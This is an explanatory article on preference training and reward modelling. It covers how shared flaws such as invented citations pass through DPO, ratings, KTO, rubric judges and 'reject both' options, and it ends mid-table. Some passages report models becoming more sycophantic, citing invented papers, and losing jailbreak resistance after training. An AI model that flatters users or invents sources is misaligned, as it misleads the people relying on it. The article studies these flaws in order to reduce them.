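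| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating the preferred answers made both models worse, because those answers came from weaker models. But training with DPO on pairs containing the same answers made both slightly better.

### Counting bold headings

A second experiment used an easily counted property, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of headings, trained the same model on them, and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

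| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model went from about six headings to 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The model already wrote more headings than either answer had, so it can't have been copying them.

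The last row is the closest thing in the experiment to a shared flaw. Both answers had too few headings by this measure, and training on them barely changed how many headings the model wrote, whereas imitation had pushed the number down toward three. By analogy, pairs in which both answers cite an invented paper may not teach a model to invent papers, but a model that already invents them will probably continue.

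The jump to 81 also suggests a risk when both answers share a flaw to slightly different degrees. If preferred answers tend to cite three invented papers and rejected ones two, DPO could train the model to cite well over three.

### Matching a much more expensive dataset

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained model and prompts, but they took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge.

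Across 11 benchmarks, the starting model averaged 57.2. Training on the cheap pairs raised its average to 63.4, and training on the original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. The 0.4 difference is best read as a tie, since both teams picked their best run from several random seeds. Qwen 2.5 3B itself averaged only 57.5.

One of the larger gains was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The trained model's score rose from 46.8 to 57.7. The two Qwen models scored 57.2 and 46.5 on this test, so their answers probably differed in truthfulness on at least some prompts. But a large gap between the two models didn't guarantee a large gain. On DROP, a reading test, they scored 31.5 and 14.1, and the trained model improved by only 0.8 points.

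The researchers also built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of different sizes. A wider quality gap generally gave better results, but the gains leveled off at a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Training a model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that because both answers were much better than the trained model's own, training against the rejected one suppressed good behavior.

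### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, with a classifier that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the ideal one. Two teachers label each point, and training pushes the student toward the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. If the two labels agree, the pushes cancel. On average, the student moves in the direction

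(better teacher's vector) − (worse teacher's vector),

with both vectors scaled to length one. The better teacher is closer to the ideal, so this difference always has a positive component in the ideal direction, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which do harm if they line up with the student's own. With many dimensions, random errors rarely line up. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions, provided training stops before the student absorbs too much of their errors.

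That figure assumes the teachers' errors are random, but the same algebra covers an error that all three models share. In the example below, the student and both teachers have an error of 0.60 in the same direction. Training adds the difference between the two teachers to the student once.

| Classifier | Correct component | Shared error | Other error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teacher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 70% |
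| Worse teacher | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 60% |
| Student before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 80% |
| Student after | 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 83% |

The student becomes more accurate, but its shared error is still 0.60. That error now affects fewer decisions because the correct component has grown. A benchmark average could therefore rise while a particular shared flaw remains.

If the better teacher's answers contained more of the error than the worse teacher's, training would increase it. Something similar may explain why OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on pairs from a larger and a smaller Qwen model.

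### Training on wrong answers only

In an earlier study, *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, discarded the correct ones, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair was less wrong. They varied how GPT-4o made its judgments and whether the answers came from Llama alone or from all three models. The table gives the range of results across these variations.

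| Task | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Filling three blanks with facts | 55.5% | 56.5–62.7% |
| Writing a biography (over 90% of claims supported) | 2.7% | 4.3–12.9% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 66.0–69.8% |
| Finding the shortest path through a network | 14.2% | 17.9–30.3% |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 56.6% | 54.8–56.5% |
| College science problems (SciBench) | 10.5% | 6.8–10.8% |

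The first four tasks have a natural measure of how wrong an answer is. For example, if the correct path length is 5, a path of length 8 is closer than one of length 11. The researchers had no such measure for the last two tasks, and training didn't help there. Two different wrong answers to a medical question may be equally far from the truth. The test sets had only about 40 to 60 questions each, so the smaller changes in the table could easily be due to chance.

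These wrong answers often had different errors. In the task with three blanks, one answer might fill the first two correctly and another only the first. Training the model to prefer the better answer can teach it about the second blank but not the third, which both answers got wrong. Another pair might differ on the third blank, so the dataset can contain information about all three blanks even though no single answer is fully correct.

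Including a correct answer in the pair still helped a lot on this task. When Yao and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of its own right and wrong answers, it filled all three blanks correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with at most 62.7% after training on wrong answers only. On shortest paths, however, training on Llama's own wrong answers worked better, reaching up to 29.2%, compared with 15.3% for the right-wrong pairs.

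More recent experiments with reasoning models also found gains from wrong answers, though smaller ones. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before this training. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0%, while training it on pairs of wrong solutions raised it to 71.9%, the smallest gain of the four combinations they tried. Even training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones helped a little. The model therefore can't have learned only from the final answers, and Lee and colleagues point to the quality of the reasoning steps.

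Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers from seven combinations of a larger and a smaller model. None of these models performed as well as Qwen3-8B. All seven combinations raised its average scores, by up to 4.7 points on reasoning and 3.0 on questions that required searching. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs contained one right answer and one wrong one, and in most pairs both were wrong. The researchers didn't train on the two groups separately, so the mixed pairs could have produced much of the gain, and the results don't prove that the pairs with two wrong answers helped.

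### Why higher-scoring pairs can work better

The *AIR* study (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score answers from 0 to 9, then built datasets that differed in quality but had similar distributions of score gaps. Training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher, averaged over several benchmarks, than training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. If only the gap mattered, the two datasets should have worked about equally well.

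He and colleagues suggest that poor answers add noise, so the contrast between two competent answers is clearer. Another possible explanation is that two answers scoring 3 and 1 share many faults, which the label doesn't identify. The study didn't record which faults the answers shared, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Choosing pairs by score may also have changed the mix of prompts, since hard prompts tend to get low-scoring answers.

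The size of the effect is also uncertain. When He and colleagues added the preference for high scores to a recipe that already used better annotation and moderate score gaps, the average rose only from 42.60 to 43.96.

Much of the disagreement with Geng and colleagues is about what counts as a weak answer. The preferred answers in their best dataset averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 in the Tülu 3 data. They were weaker than GPT-4o's selections but decent in absolute terms, and about as good as the trained model's own answers. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters below that level. Preferred answers from the much weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the average only to 59.3. Both studies are consistent with a rule that the preferred answer should be reasonably competent and clearly better than the rejected one.

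### Low quality is not the same as a shared flaw

Neither result solves the problem of shared flaws, because a pair of answers can have low quality or a shared flaw without having both.

Suppose two answers to the nap question both ramble, but one admits that it has no such study to cite, while the other cites an invented one. Both are poor, but the label can still teach the model not to invent papers. Suppose instead that two beautifully written answers cite the same invented paper. A judge who doesn't look it up might score them 9 and 7. The pair would pass He and colleagues' quality filter and have a moderate score gap, but the label would contain no information about the citation.

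What a model learns about a flaw from a comparison depends on whether the two answers differ in it. For a linear reward model, this follows exactly from the gradient, and the bold-heading experiment showed much the same result in a real language model.

Sun and colleagues give a less controlled example with search agents, which look things up before answering. Before training, Qwen3-8B checked information in 57.2% of sampled attempts and adapted its searches in 23.6%. Training on pairs from two Qwen3 models raised checking to 75.9% and lowered adaptive search to 14.7%. Training on pairs from two versions of Search-R1, a model built for searching, lowered checking to 5.3% and raised adaptive search to 88.9%. Both sets of pairs raised overall scores, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed the drop in checking caused by the Search-R1 pairs.

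The two sets of pairs probably differed in these behaviors, but Sun and colleagues measured the behaviors only in the trained models. Their training method also included some direct imitation of the preferred answers, which could account for part of the change.

### When other prompts could remove the flaw

A flaw that both answers share on one prompt may appear in only one answer on another, and what the model learns there could carry over. The approximate formula for a neural reward model shows when this should happen. Suppose an honest answer to a history question beats an equally clear one that invents a reference. If inventing the history reference adds a vector u to the hidden representation and inventing a nap study adds a vector v, the first training step changes the score for the nap fabrication by

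−0.5 × u·v.

If both vectors have length one and point the same way, the fabrication's score drops by half a point. If u·v is 0.2, it drops by a tenth of a point, and if the vectors are perpendicular, it doesn't change. So what the network learns from one fabrication affects the other only to the extent that it represents the two as similar.

Habits should therefore transfer better than facts. A model may invent references or accept false premises in much the same way across many topics. But learning to prefer the right birthday for one scientist doesn't teach it the birthday of another, although it might be possible to teach it to say "I don't know" more often.

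Several experiments show that preference training can carry over to new kinds of prompts. Lee and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but scores on science and coding tests also rose, and they rose more when there was a larger gap between the models that wrote the two solutions. Sun and colleagues' best reasoning pairs used only grade-school mathematics questions, yet Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 42.1 to 46.5.

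Yao and colleagues' results suggest a limit to what a model can learn from flawed answers. After training on shortest paths, Llama's wrong answers to a different network problem improved from 0.11 to about 0.34 on a scale where 1 is correct, but its accuracy changed little, from 6.9% to between 6.6% and 10.9%.

The safety results in Geng and colleagues' paper are less encouraging. Their starting model resisted 90.1% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. After training on the Qwen pairs that matched Tülu 3, it resisted only 74.7%. The researchers suggest this happened because the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. But resistance also fell, to 82.0%, after training on Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama model was harder to jailbreak. A difference between two models may not help if the training prompts rarely bring it out, and Geng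 and colleagues suspect that these prompts didn't.

None of these experiments kept a flaw equal on one group of prompts while varying it on another. Researchers could adapt the bold-heading test to do this. On cooking prompts, both answers in each pair would have three headings, while on travel prompts, one would have three and the other two. After training, researchers would count the headings in new answers about cooking. They could run the same test with invented citations or false premises. A better average score is weak evidence that training on other prompts has removed a flaw until a developer has checked the prompts where every answer had it.

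## Rating each answer on its own

An absolute rating can record that both nap answers are bad, which a pairwise comparison can't. A rater who looks up the paper and finds it was invented can give each answer 2 out of 5.

### Regression reward models

A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves. For each rated answer, with s for the rating, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)².

Adding 100 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but it would make every predicted rating wrong by 100. Ratings therefore determine the absolute level of the scores, which comparisons cannot.

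The linear reward model from the nap example shows where a penalty can come from. Suppose it now has a baseline b as well as weights for clarity (w₁) and invented citations (w₂). A rater gives both nap answers a 2 and gives a 5 to a clear, accurate answer to a history question.

| Answer | Clarity | Invented citation | Rating | What the model has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, fabricated | 1 | 1 | 2 | b + w₁ + w₂ = 2 |
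| B: muddled, fabricated | 0 | 1 | 2 | b + w₂ = 2 |
| History answer | 1 | 0 | 5 | b + w₁ = 5 |

The only solution is b = 5, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −3. The model now subtracts three points for an invented citation, although both nap answers had one. It would give a 5 to the honest nap answer, which nobody rated.

The clarity weight is zero because the rater gave A and B the same score, even though A is easier to read. A coarse scale loses small differences like this one.

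The penalty of −3 also depends on comparing a nap question with a history question. If the rater would have given a 2 to any answer about naps, the model's penalty for the citation reflects something else. Rating answers to more prompts would help unless the prompts that tend to get low ratings also tend to lead to invented sources, as hard questions might.

Differences between raters can mislead the model in the same way. If a strict rater graded the nap answers and a generous one graded the history answer, part of the three points is the difference between the two people. Raters may also be judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. When they removed the least consistent raters from preference datasets, average ratings shifted by 13.2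 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Developers can correct for differences in raters' strictness by subtracting each rater's average score. But if a rater has graded only answers that share a flaw, the subtraction also removes the penalty for that flaw. Mixing in some answers of known quality would avoid this and help detect when a rater's standards drift.

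### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators score each of two answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then say which answer was better and by how much. Their choices usually matched the difference in helpfulness scores (correlation 0.90). But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one answer.

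The researchers then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, standard Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

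Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, as long as the comparisons included how strong each preference was. Using both was slightly better, which makes sense if comparisons capture small differences that ratings miss.

RewardBench checks only whether a model ranks the better answer higher, so these results don't show which kind of training makes a model better at recognizing when both answers are bad. Comparing what the scores mean is more informative. Wang and colleagues note that their regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can therefore discard every answer that scores below 2, even if that leaves none for some prompts. The scores of their best combined model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a single score meant little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

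The combined model lost its fixed scale because the second stage of training used only comparisons. A developer could keep the scale by using both losses at once. Suppose the rater gives both nap answers a 2 but prefers A, and the loss is

(r(A) − 2)² + (r(B) − 2)² − log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The scores that minimize it are about 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B. Both stay low, and the clearer answer still scores higher.

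### Desirable and undesirable answers

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, trains a language model directly on absolute judgments, much as DPO trains one on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt, one answer and a label marking the answer as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

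As in DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable it has become since training began:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The loss on an example is

- λ_D [1 − σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀))] if the answer is desirable
- λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y)))] if it is undesirable.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example counts, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model currently gives, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the reference policy.

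Sampling new answers to calculate z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They match each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, average the resulting values of r, and use zero if the average is negative. They use the same estimate for every example in the batch and treat it as a constant during training.

In DPO, the rejected answer in effect serves as the reference point for the preferred one, so the two have to move apart, whereas KTO can lower the probability of both. Suppose both nap answers are undesirable, β is 0.1 and λ_U is 1. At the start of training, when r and z₀ are zero, KTO pushes down the log-probability of each answer with a strength of 0.025. DPO with the same β would push A up and B down, each with a strength of 0.05.

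This works only if the labels are absolute. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues used existing preference data and labeled every preferred answer desirable and every rejected answer undesirable. They call this assumption naive. It makes the clear fabrication about naps a desirable answer, so KTO makes it more likely, just as DPO does.

The experiments do show that KTO can learn without pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset reached 53.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics with KTO, compared with 40.0% with DPO. With only one answer per prompt, KTO still reached 50.0%. In another experiment, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers, which left most undesirable answers without a partner. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO's loss to train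 models that write code.

### Rubrics, and raters who miss the flaw

A rating of 2 doesn't show what is wrong with an answer, but a rubric can, because the judge marks each criterion separately. Suppose a rubric gives one point for staying on topic, one for clear writing and three if every cited paper exists. The clearly written fabrication about naps scores 2, the muddled one scores 1, and the honest answer scores 5. Both fabrications fail the criterion on cited papers, so a developer can identify the shared flaw from the marks.

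The rater still has to notice the flaw. A rater who doesn't look up the cited paper might give the clear answer a 5 and the muddled one a 4. These ratings do more harm than a comparison would, because the 5 teaches a regression model that an answer with an invented source can be excellent. Including the paper's existence as a rating criterion at least reminds the rater to check.

Language models often do this marking, and they may share the misconceptions of the model they judge. The risk is most obvious when a model marks its own answers, as in the training of DeepSeek-V4. Judges from different companies can also share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical criteria to three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning. They used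 5,003 judgments with human labels.

On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. The companies' more expensive models repeated these errors too. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, although noise in those labels could explain part of this.

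Absolute scores from these judges can also be poorly calibrated. On answers from HelpSteer2, the dataset that supplied the ratings for HelpSteer2-Preference, the three language models matched the human rating 39% to 55% of the time, while constant ratings matched it 60%. On most of the graded panels, the language models also scored answers lower than people did, so applying a cutoff chosen from human ratings to the models' scores could reject too many answers.

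Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

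k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

With this correlation, no number of judges would equal more than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%.

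Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the 51 errors may be matters of opinion. The task also wasn't grading chatbot answers. But a test on RewardBench pairs gave a similar result, with nine judges again worth about two independent votes. Agreement among several AI judges that the citation in a nap answer is acceptable is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent checks.

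### Strength of preference is not an absolute rating

Ordinal feedback records only which of two answers is better, while cardinal feedback measures how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm trained only on ordinal feedback can always choose the best available model.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical answer and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. The developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical ordinal data. An algorithm given this data has to choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them.

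To measure strength of preference, the researchers asked people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 of these judgments in total. By the labelers' own account, this took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. The researchers then changed the DPO loss so that the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards had to match the payment w:

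[β log (π(better | x) / π_ref(better | x)) − β log (π(worse | x) / π_ref(worse | x)) − w]².

In a small experiment with models that differed on three prompts, this method favored the model the labeler preferred overall 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In full training runs, it did better on pairs where one answer was better in substance (47.2% against 44.8%), while DPO did better on pairs that differed in style (66.7% against 55.6%). Both models were weak on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with win rates of 5.9% and 3.8%.

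Cardinal feedback of this kind still doesn't expose a shared flaw. A user might pay a few cents to get the clear fabrication about naps instead of the muddled one, but that amount doesn't show that both are nearly worthless. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the best model if the data cover every pair of possible answers. Some of those pairs would include the honest answer, but a model that always invents its sources doesn't supply it.

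The payments could help indirectly. If people pay a lot to avoid a fabrication in a mixed pair on another prompt, training on that pair will penalize fabrication more, and the penalty may carry over to the nap answers.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparing each nap answer with an answer to a different prompt can show that both nap answers are bad. Suppose a judge prefers the clear, accurate history answer to the equally clear fabrication. As with a mixed pair, the first training step lowers the citation weight by 0.5. Comparing the muddled fabrication with the history answer would lower it too.

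Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model does not mathematically require both answers to come from the same prompt. They prove that, under certain assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes it easier for annotators to choose correctly.

They tested this with 40,000 comparisons for each of six language models. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at choosing among 500 answers to a new prompt than those trained on ordinary comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, where reward models trained on ordinary comparisons often didn't help at all. When the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers, cross-prompt comparisons helped little but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs were much closer to the similar-quality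 case.

The experiments, however, used an existing reward model instead of human annotators, and it could score every answer on the same scale. People would have to decide whether a poem about a goldfish is better than an explanation of a tax rule, and they might just choose the topic they like more. The experiments also measured overall quality, not any particular flaw. For a shared flaw, it would probably work better to compare answers to similar prompts, such as two requests for scientific studies, and to ask only which answer uses its sources more honestly.

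### Training on scores or on score differences

Even when developers have absolute ratings, they can train on the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numerical scores to compare a pointwise method, which predicts each score, with a pairwise method, which predicts the difference between the scores of two answers to one prompt. Taking the difference removes anything that affects all the answers to a prompt equally, such as a strict rater, a difficult question or the penalty for a shared flaw.

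One of their simulations closely resembles the shortage of mixed pairs. Nearly all the answers to a prompt were of one kind, and when the other kind appeared with a probability of 2%, only about 4% of pairs contained both. The pointwise method chose better answers in every run when nothing else affected the scores of a whole prompt. As the researchers added larger prompt-wide disturbances that the model couldn't represent, the pairwise method overtook the pointwise one. Ratings are therefore most useful when mixed pairs are rare, as long as raters apply roughly the same standard to every prompt.

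Lee and colleagues tested both methods on real language model answers, using public reward models to score between 2 and 512 answers to each of 800 training prompts. With 64 or more answers per prompt, the pairwise method was significantly better than the pointwise method at choosing an answer to a new prompt. With 512, the gap between the chosen answer and the best one was 10–24% smaller. This test, too, measures only choices between answers to the same prompt.

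Other recent comparisons disagree, partly because they measure different things:

- The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator with each kind of reward model. Its developers preferred the results of absolute human scores and made them the default, arguing that scores capture how good an image is while comparisons capture only which is better.
- In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving scenes, a pairwise model predicted human preferences with 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for a pointwise one.
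- *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that pairwise training was better at reducing the number of wrong reasoning steps that a model accepts as right. Its data included both correct and incorrect steps, so the contrast that a shared flaw removes was available.

During reinforcement learning, scoring each answer on its own can be more practical than comparing answers because it can require fewer evaluations. *Think Before You Score* (2026) explains that scoring a group of G answers takes G evaluations, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. For 64 answers, that is 64 evaluations against 2,016. To address this, the paper rewards each answer with its own score but includes comparisons when training the reward model.

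A model that scores each answer separately may still have been trained on pairwise preferences. *IRPM* (2026) trains its model this way because absolute ratings cost more to collect. The model's scores can therefore still miss a flaw that both answers share. Even with absolute ratings, keeping scores consistent across topics and difficulty levels is hard, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this the main weakness of pointwise models.

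### Where the probability goes

A model can learn from low ratings to avoid both nap answers, but not what to write instead. Suppose it gives the clear fabrication a 20% chance, the muddled one 10%, the honest answer 10%, answers that cite other invented papers 30%, and harmless but unhelpful answers 30%. Training then cuts the first two to 2% and 1%, and all the others grow in proportion. The honest answer rises only to about 14%. The total chance of an invented paper falls only from 60% to about 45%, because the unrated fabrications become more common.

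Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a similar effect in KTO. A model that has already learned to imitate the desirable answers tends to "scatter" the probability it takes from undesirable ones. In a real network, penalizing two fabrications may also make similar ones less likely, but the two ratings don't guarantee this.

A regression reward model can do better because it scores new answers during reinforcement learning. If it has learned to penalize invented papers in general, it will give low scores to fabrications that nobody rated and a high score to the honest answer whenever the model being trained writes one. But many training algorithms then make each reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. For their best-performing chatbot, Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and subtracted from each answer's reward the average of the other three. If all four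 answers cite an invented paper and get the same low score, every result is zero, as in GRPO. A developer can still use the original scores to find prompts where every answer scored badly.

KTO doesn't subtract an average for each prompt, so it can push down all the answers to a prompt, but it still needs examples of what to write. When there is one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable one 10 to 15 times as much weight. If the model has never written an honest answer about naps, that answer has to come from another source before it can be given any weight.

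## Letting annotators reject both answers

A comparison form can include a button for marking both answers as bad. An annotator who searches for the paper cited in the nap answers and finds nothing can then reject both instead of picking the clearer one.

A tie means only that neither answer is better than the other. With a "both are bad" button, annotators can judge each answer against a standard that doesn't depend on the other. The two answers needn't be equally bad. An annotator might reject both nap answers and still find the muddled one much worse.

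### The outside option

Economists faced a similar problem when studying what people buy. Someone who prefers one brand of tea to another may still buy neither, so a model that only predicts the choice between brands can't predict sales. Economists call buying nothing the *outside option*. They usually analyze such decisions with discrete-choice models, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s and used to study how commuters choose between cars, buses and trains.

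Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, adapt McFadden's model to preference data. The annotator sees one or more answers and chooses one or rejects them all. Each option, including rejection, has an underlying value. The annotator's judgment adds a random error to each value, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing an option is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' values.

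Now measure every value relative to the value of rejecting. Rejection then has a score of 0, and since exp(0) = 1, the probabilities for a pair are

P(A chosen) = exp(r(x, A)) / [1 + exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

P(both rejected) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))].

The 1 in the denominator fixes the level of the scores. Adding the same constant to both answers' scores leaves a Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, but here it changes how often annotators should reject the pair. Dividing one formula by the other gives

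r(x, A) = log [P(A chosen) / P(both rejected)],

so a positive score means that annotators choose the answer more often than they reject the pair.

Suppose the two nap answers would score 1 and 0 if the paper were real, and annotators subtract two points if it is invented. The table shows what annotators would do in each case.

| Scores of A and B | A chosen | B chosen | Both rejected | Odds of A over B |
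|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (real paper) | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 2.7 to 1 |
| −1 and −2 (invented paper) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% | 2.7 to 1 |

In both rows, 73% of the annotators who choose an answer choose A, but the share who reject both answers triples when the paper is invented.

Like low ratings, a high rejection rate may be due to the prompt rather than the citation. Rho and Lee let the value of rejecting vary from prompt to prompt, because people may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. Taking two points off both answers produces the same rejection rate as raising the threshold by two points.

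The assumption of independent errors also fits shared flaws badly. Under the formula, annotators reject a single answer with a score of −1 about 73% of the time. They reject both of two such answers 58% of the time, and all of ten only 21% of the time, because each extra answer is another chance for a random error to make an answer look acceptable. But if all ten answers cite the same invented paper, an annotator who objects to it in one will object to it in all of them. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their setting but say that tasks with correlated alternatives would need a richer model.

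### What one vote changes

The linear reward model from the nap example shows what a rejection does in training. The loss for a rejected pair is

log [1 + exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))],

and a training step lowers each answer's score in proportion to its current probability of being chosen. With all weights at zero, A, B and rejection each have a probability of one third. The table compares one step of size 1 after three possible votes. C is the honest, slightly plainer answer that the annotator never saw.

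| Vote | Clarity weight | Citation weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with no option to reject | +0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both rejected | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.20 |
| A, with an option to reject | +0.67 | +0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

After a rejection, the honest answer scores higher than both fabrications, although nobody has rated it or compared it with anything. The step also lowers the clarity weight, because one of the rejected answers was clear and the label doesn't include the reason for the rejection. The muddled fabrication now scores higher than the clear one. Correcting this would require other pairs in which annotators prefer clear answers.

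In the last row, the annotator doesn't look up the paper and chooses A. Because rejection was possible, this choice in effect calls A acceptable, and the reward model gives invented citations a bonus of 0.33. As with absolute ratings, a missed flaw does more harm here than in an ordinary comparison.

### Choosing the least bad of many

Developers also use reward models after training, to choose which answer the user sees. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If all N answers cite invented papers, the system still returns one of them.

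A reward model with a meaningful zero makes it possible to reject all N answers. But its scores contain errors, and the more bad answers it scores, the more likely it is to score one above zero. Suppose 97% of the answers to hard prompts score below zero. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 scores above zero is 62%, even if none of them is good. Rho and Lee show that for prompts where acceptable answers are very rare, the risk of accepting a bad answer grows with N.

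They tested this by having a small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, continue movie reviews so that they sounded positive. A sentiment classifier stood in for the annotators. The researchers rescaled its output to run from −1 to 1, added random errors, and recorded a vote for the option with the highest value, which could be either of two continuations or rejection, which had a value of 0. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these votes.

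As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected reviews improved, but the number of unacceptable reviews that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210. To reduce these failures, Rho and Lee split the 32 samples into two rounds and raised the acceptance threshold above zero. The system accepts the best of the first 16 reviews if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise, it draws 16 more and accepts the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.748. If no review meets either threshold, the system can decline to answer.

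They set these cutoffs using prompts on which the model almost never wrote an acceptable review. The cutoff for N answers is the score that the best of N exceeds as often as a single answer exceeds zero. If 97% of answers score below zero, as in the example, the cutoff for 32 answers would be at about the 99.9th percentile.

| Method, with up to 32 samples | Unacceptable reviews accepted | Acceptable reviews turned away |
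|---|---|---|
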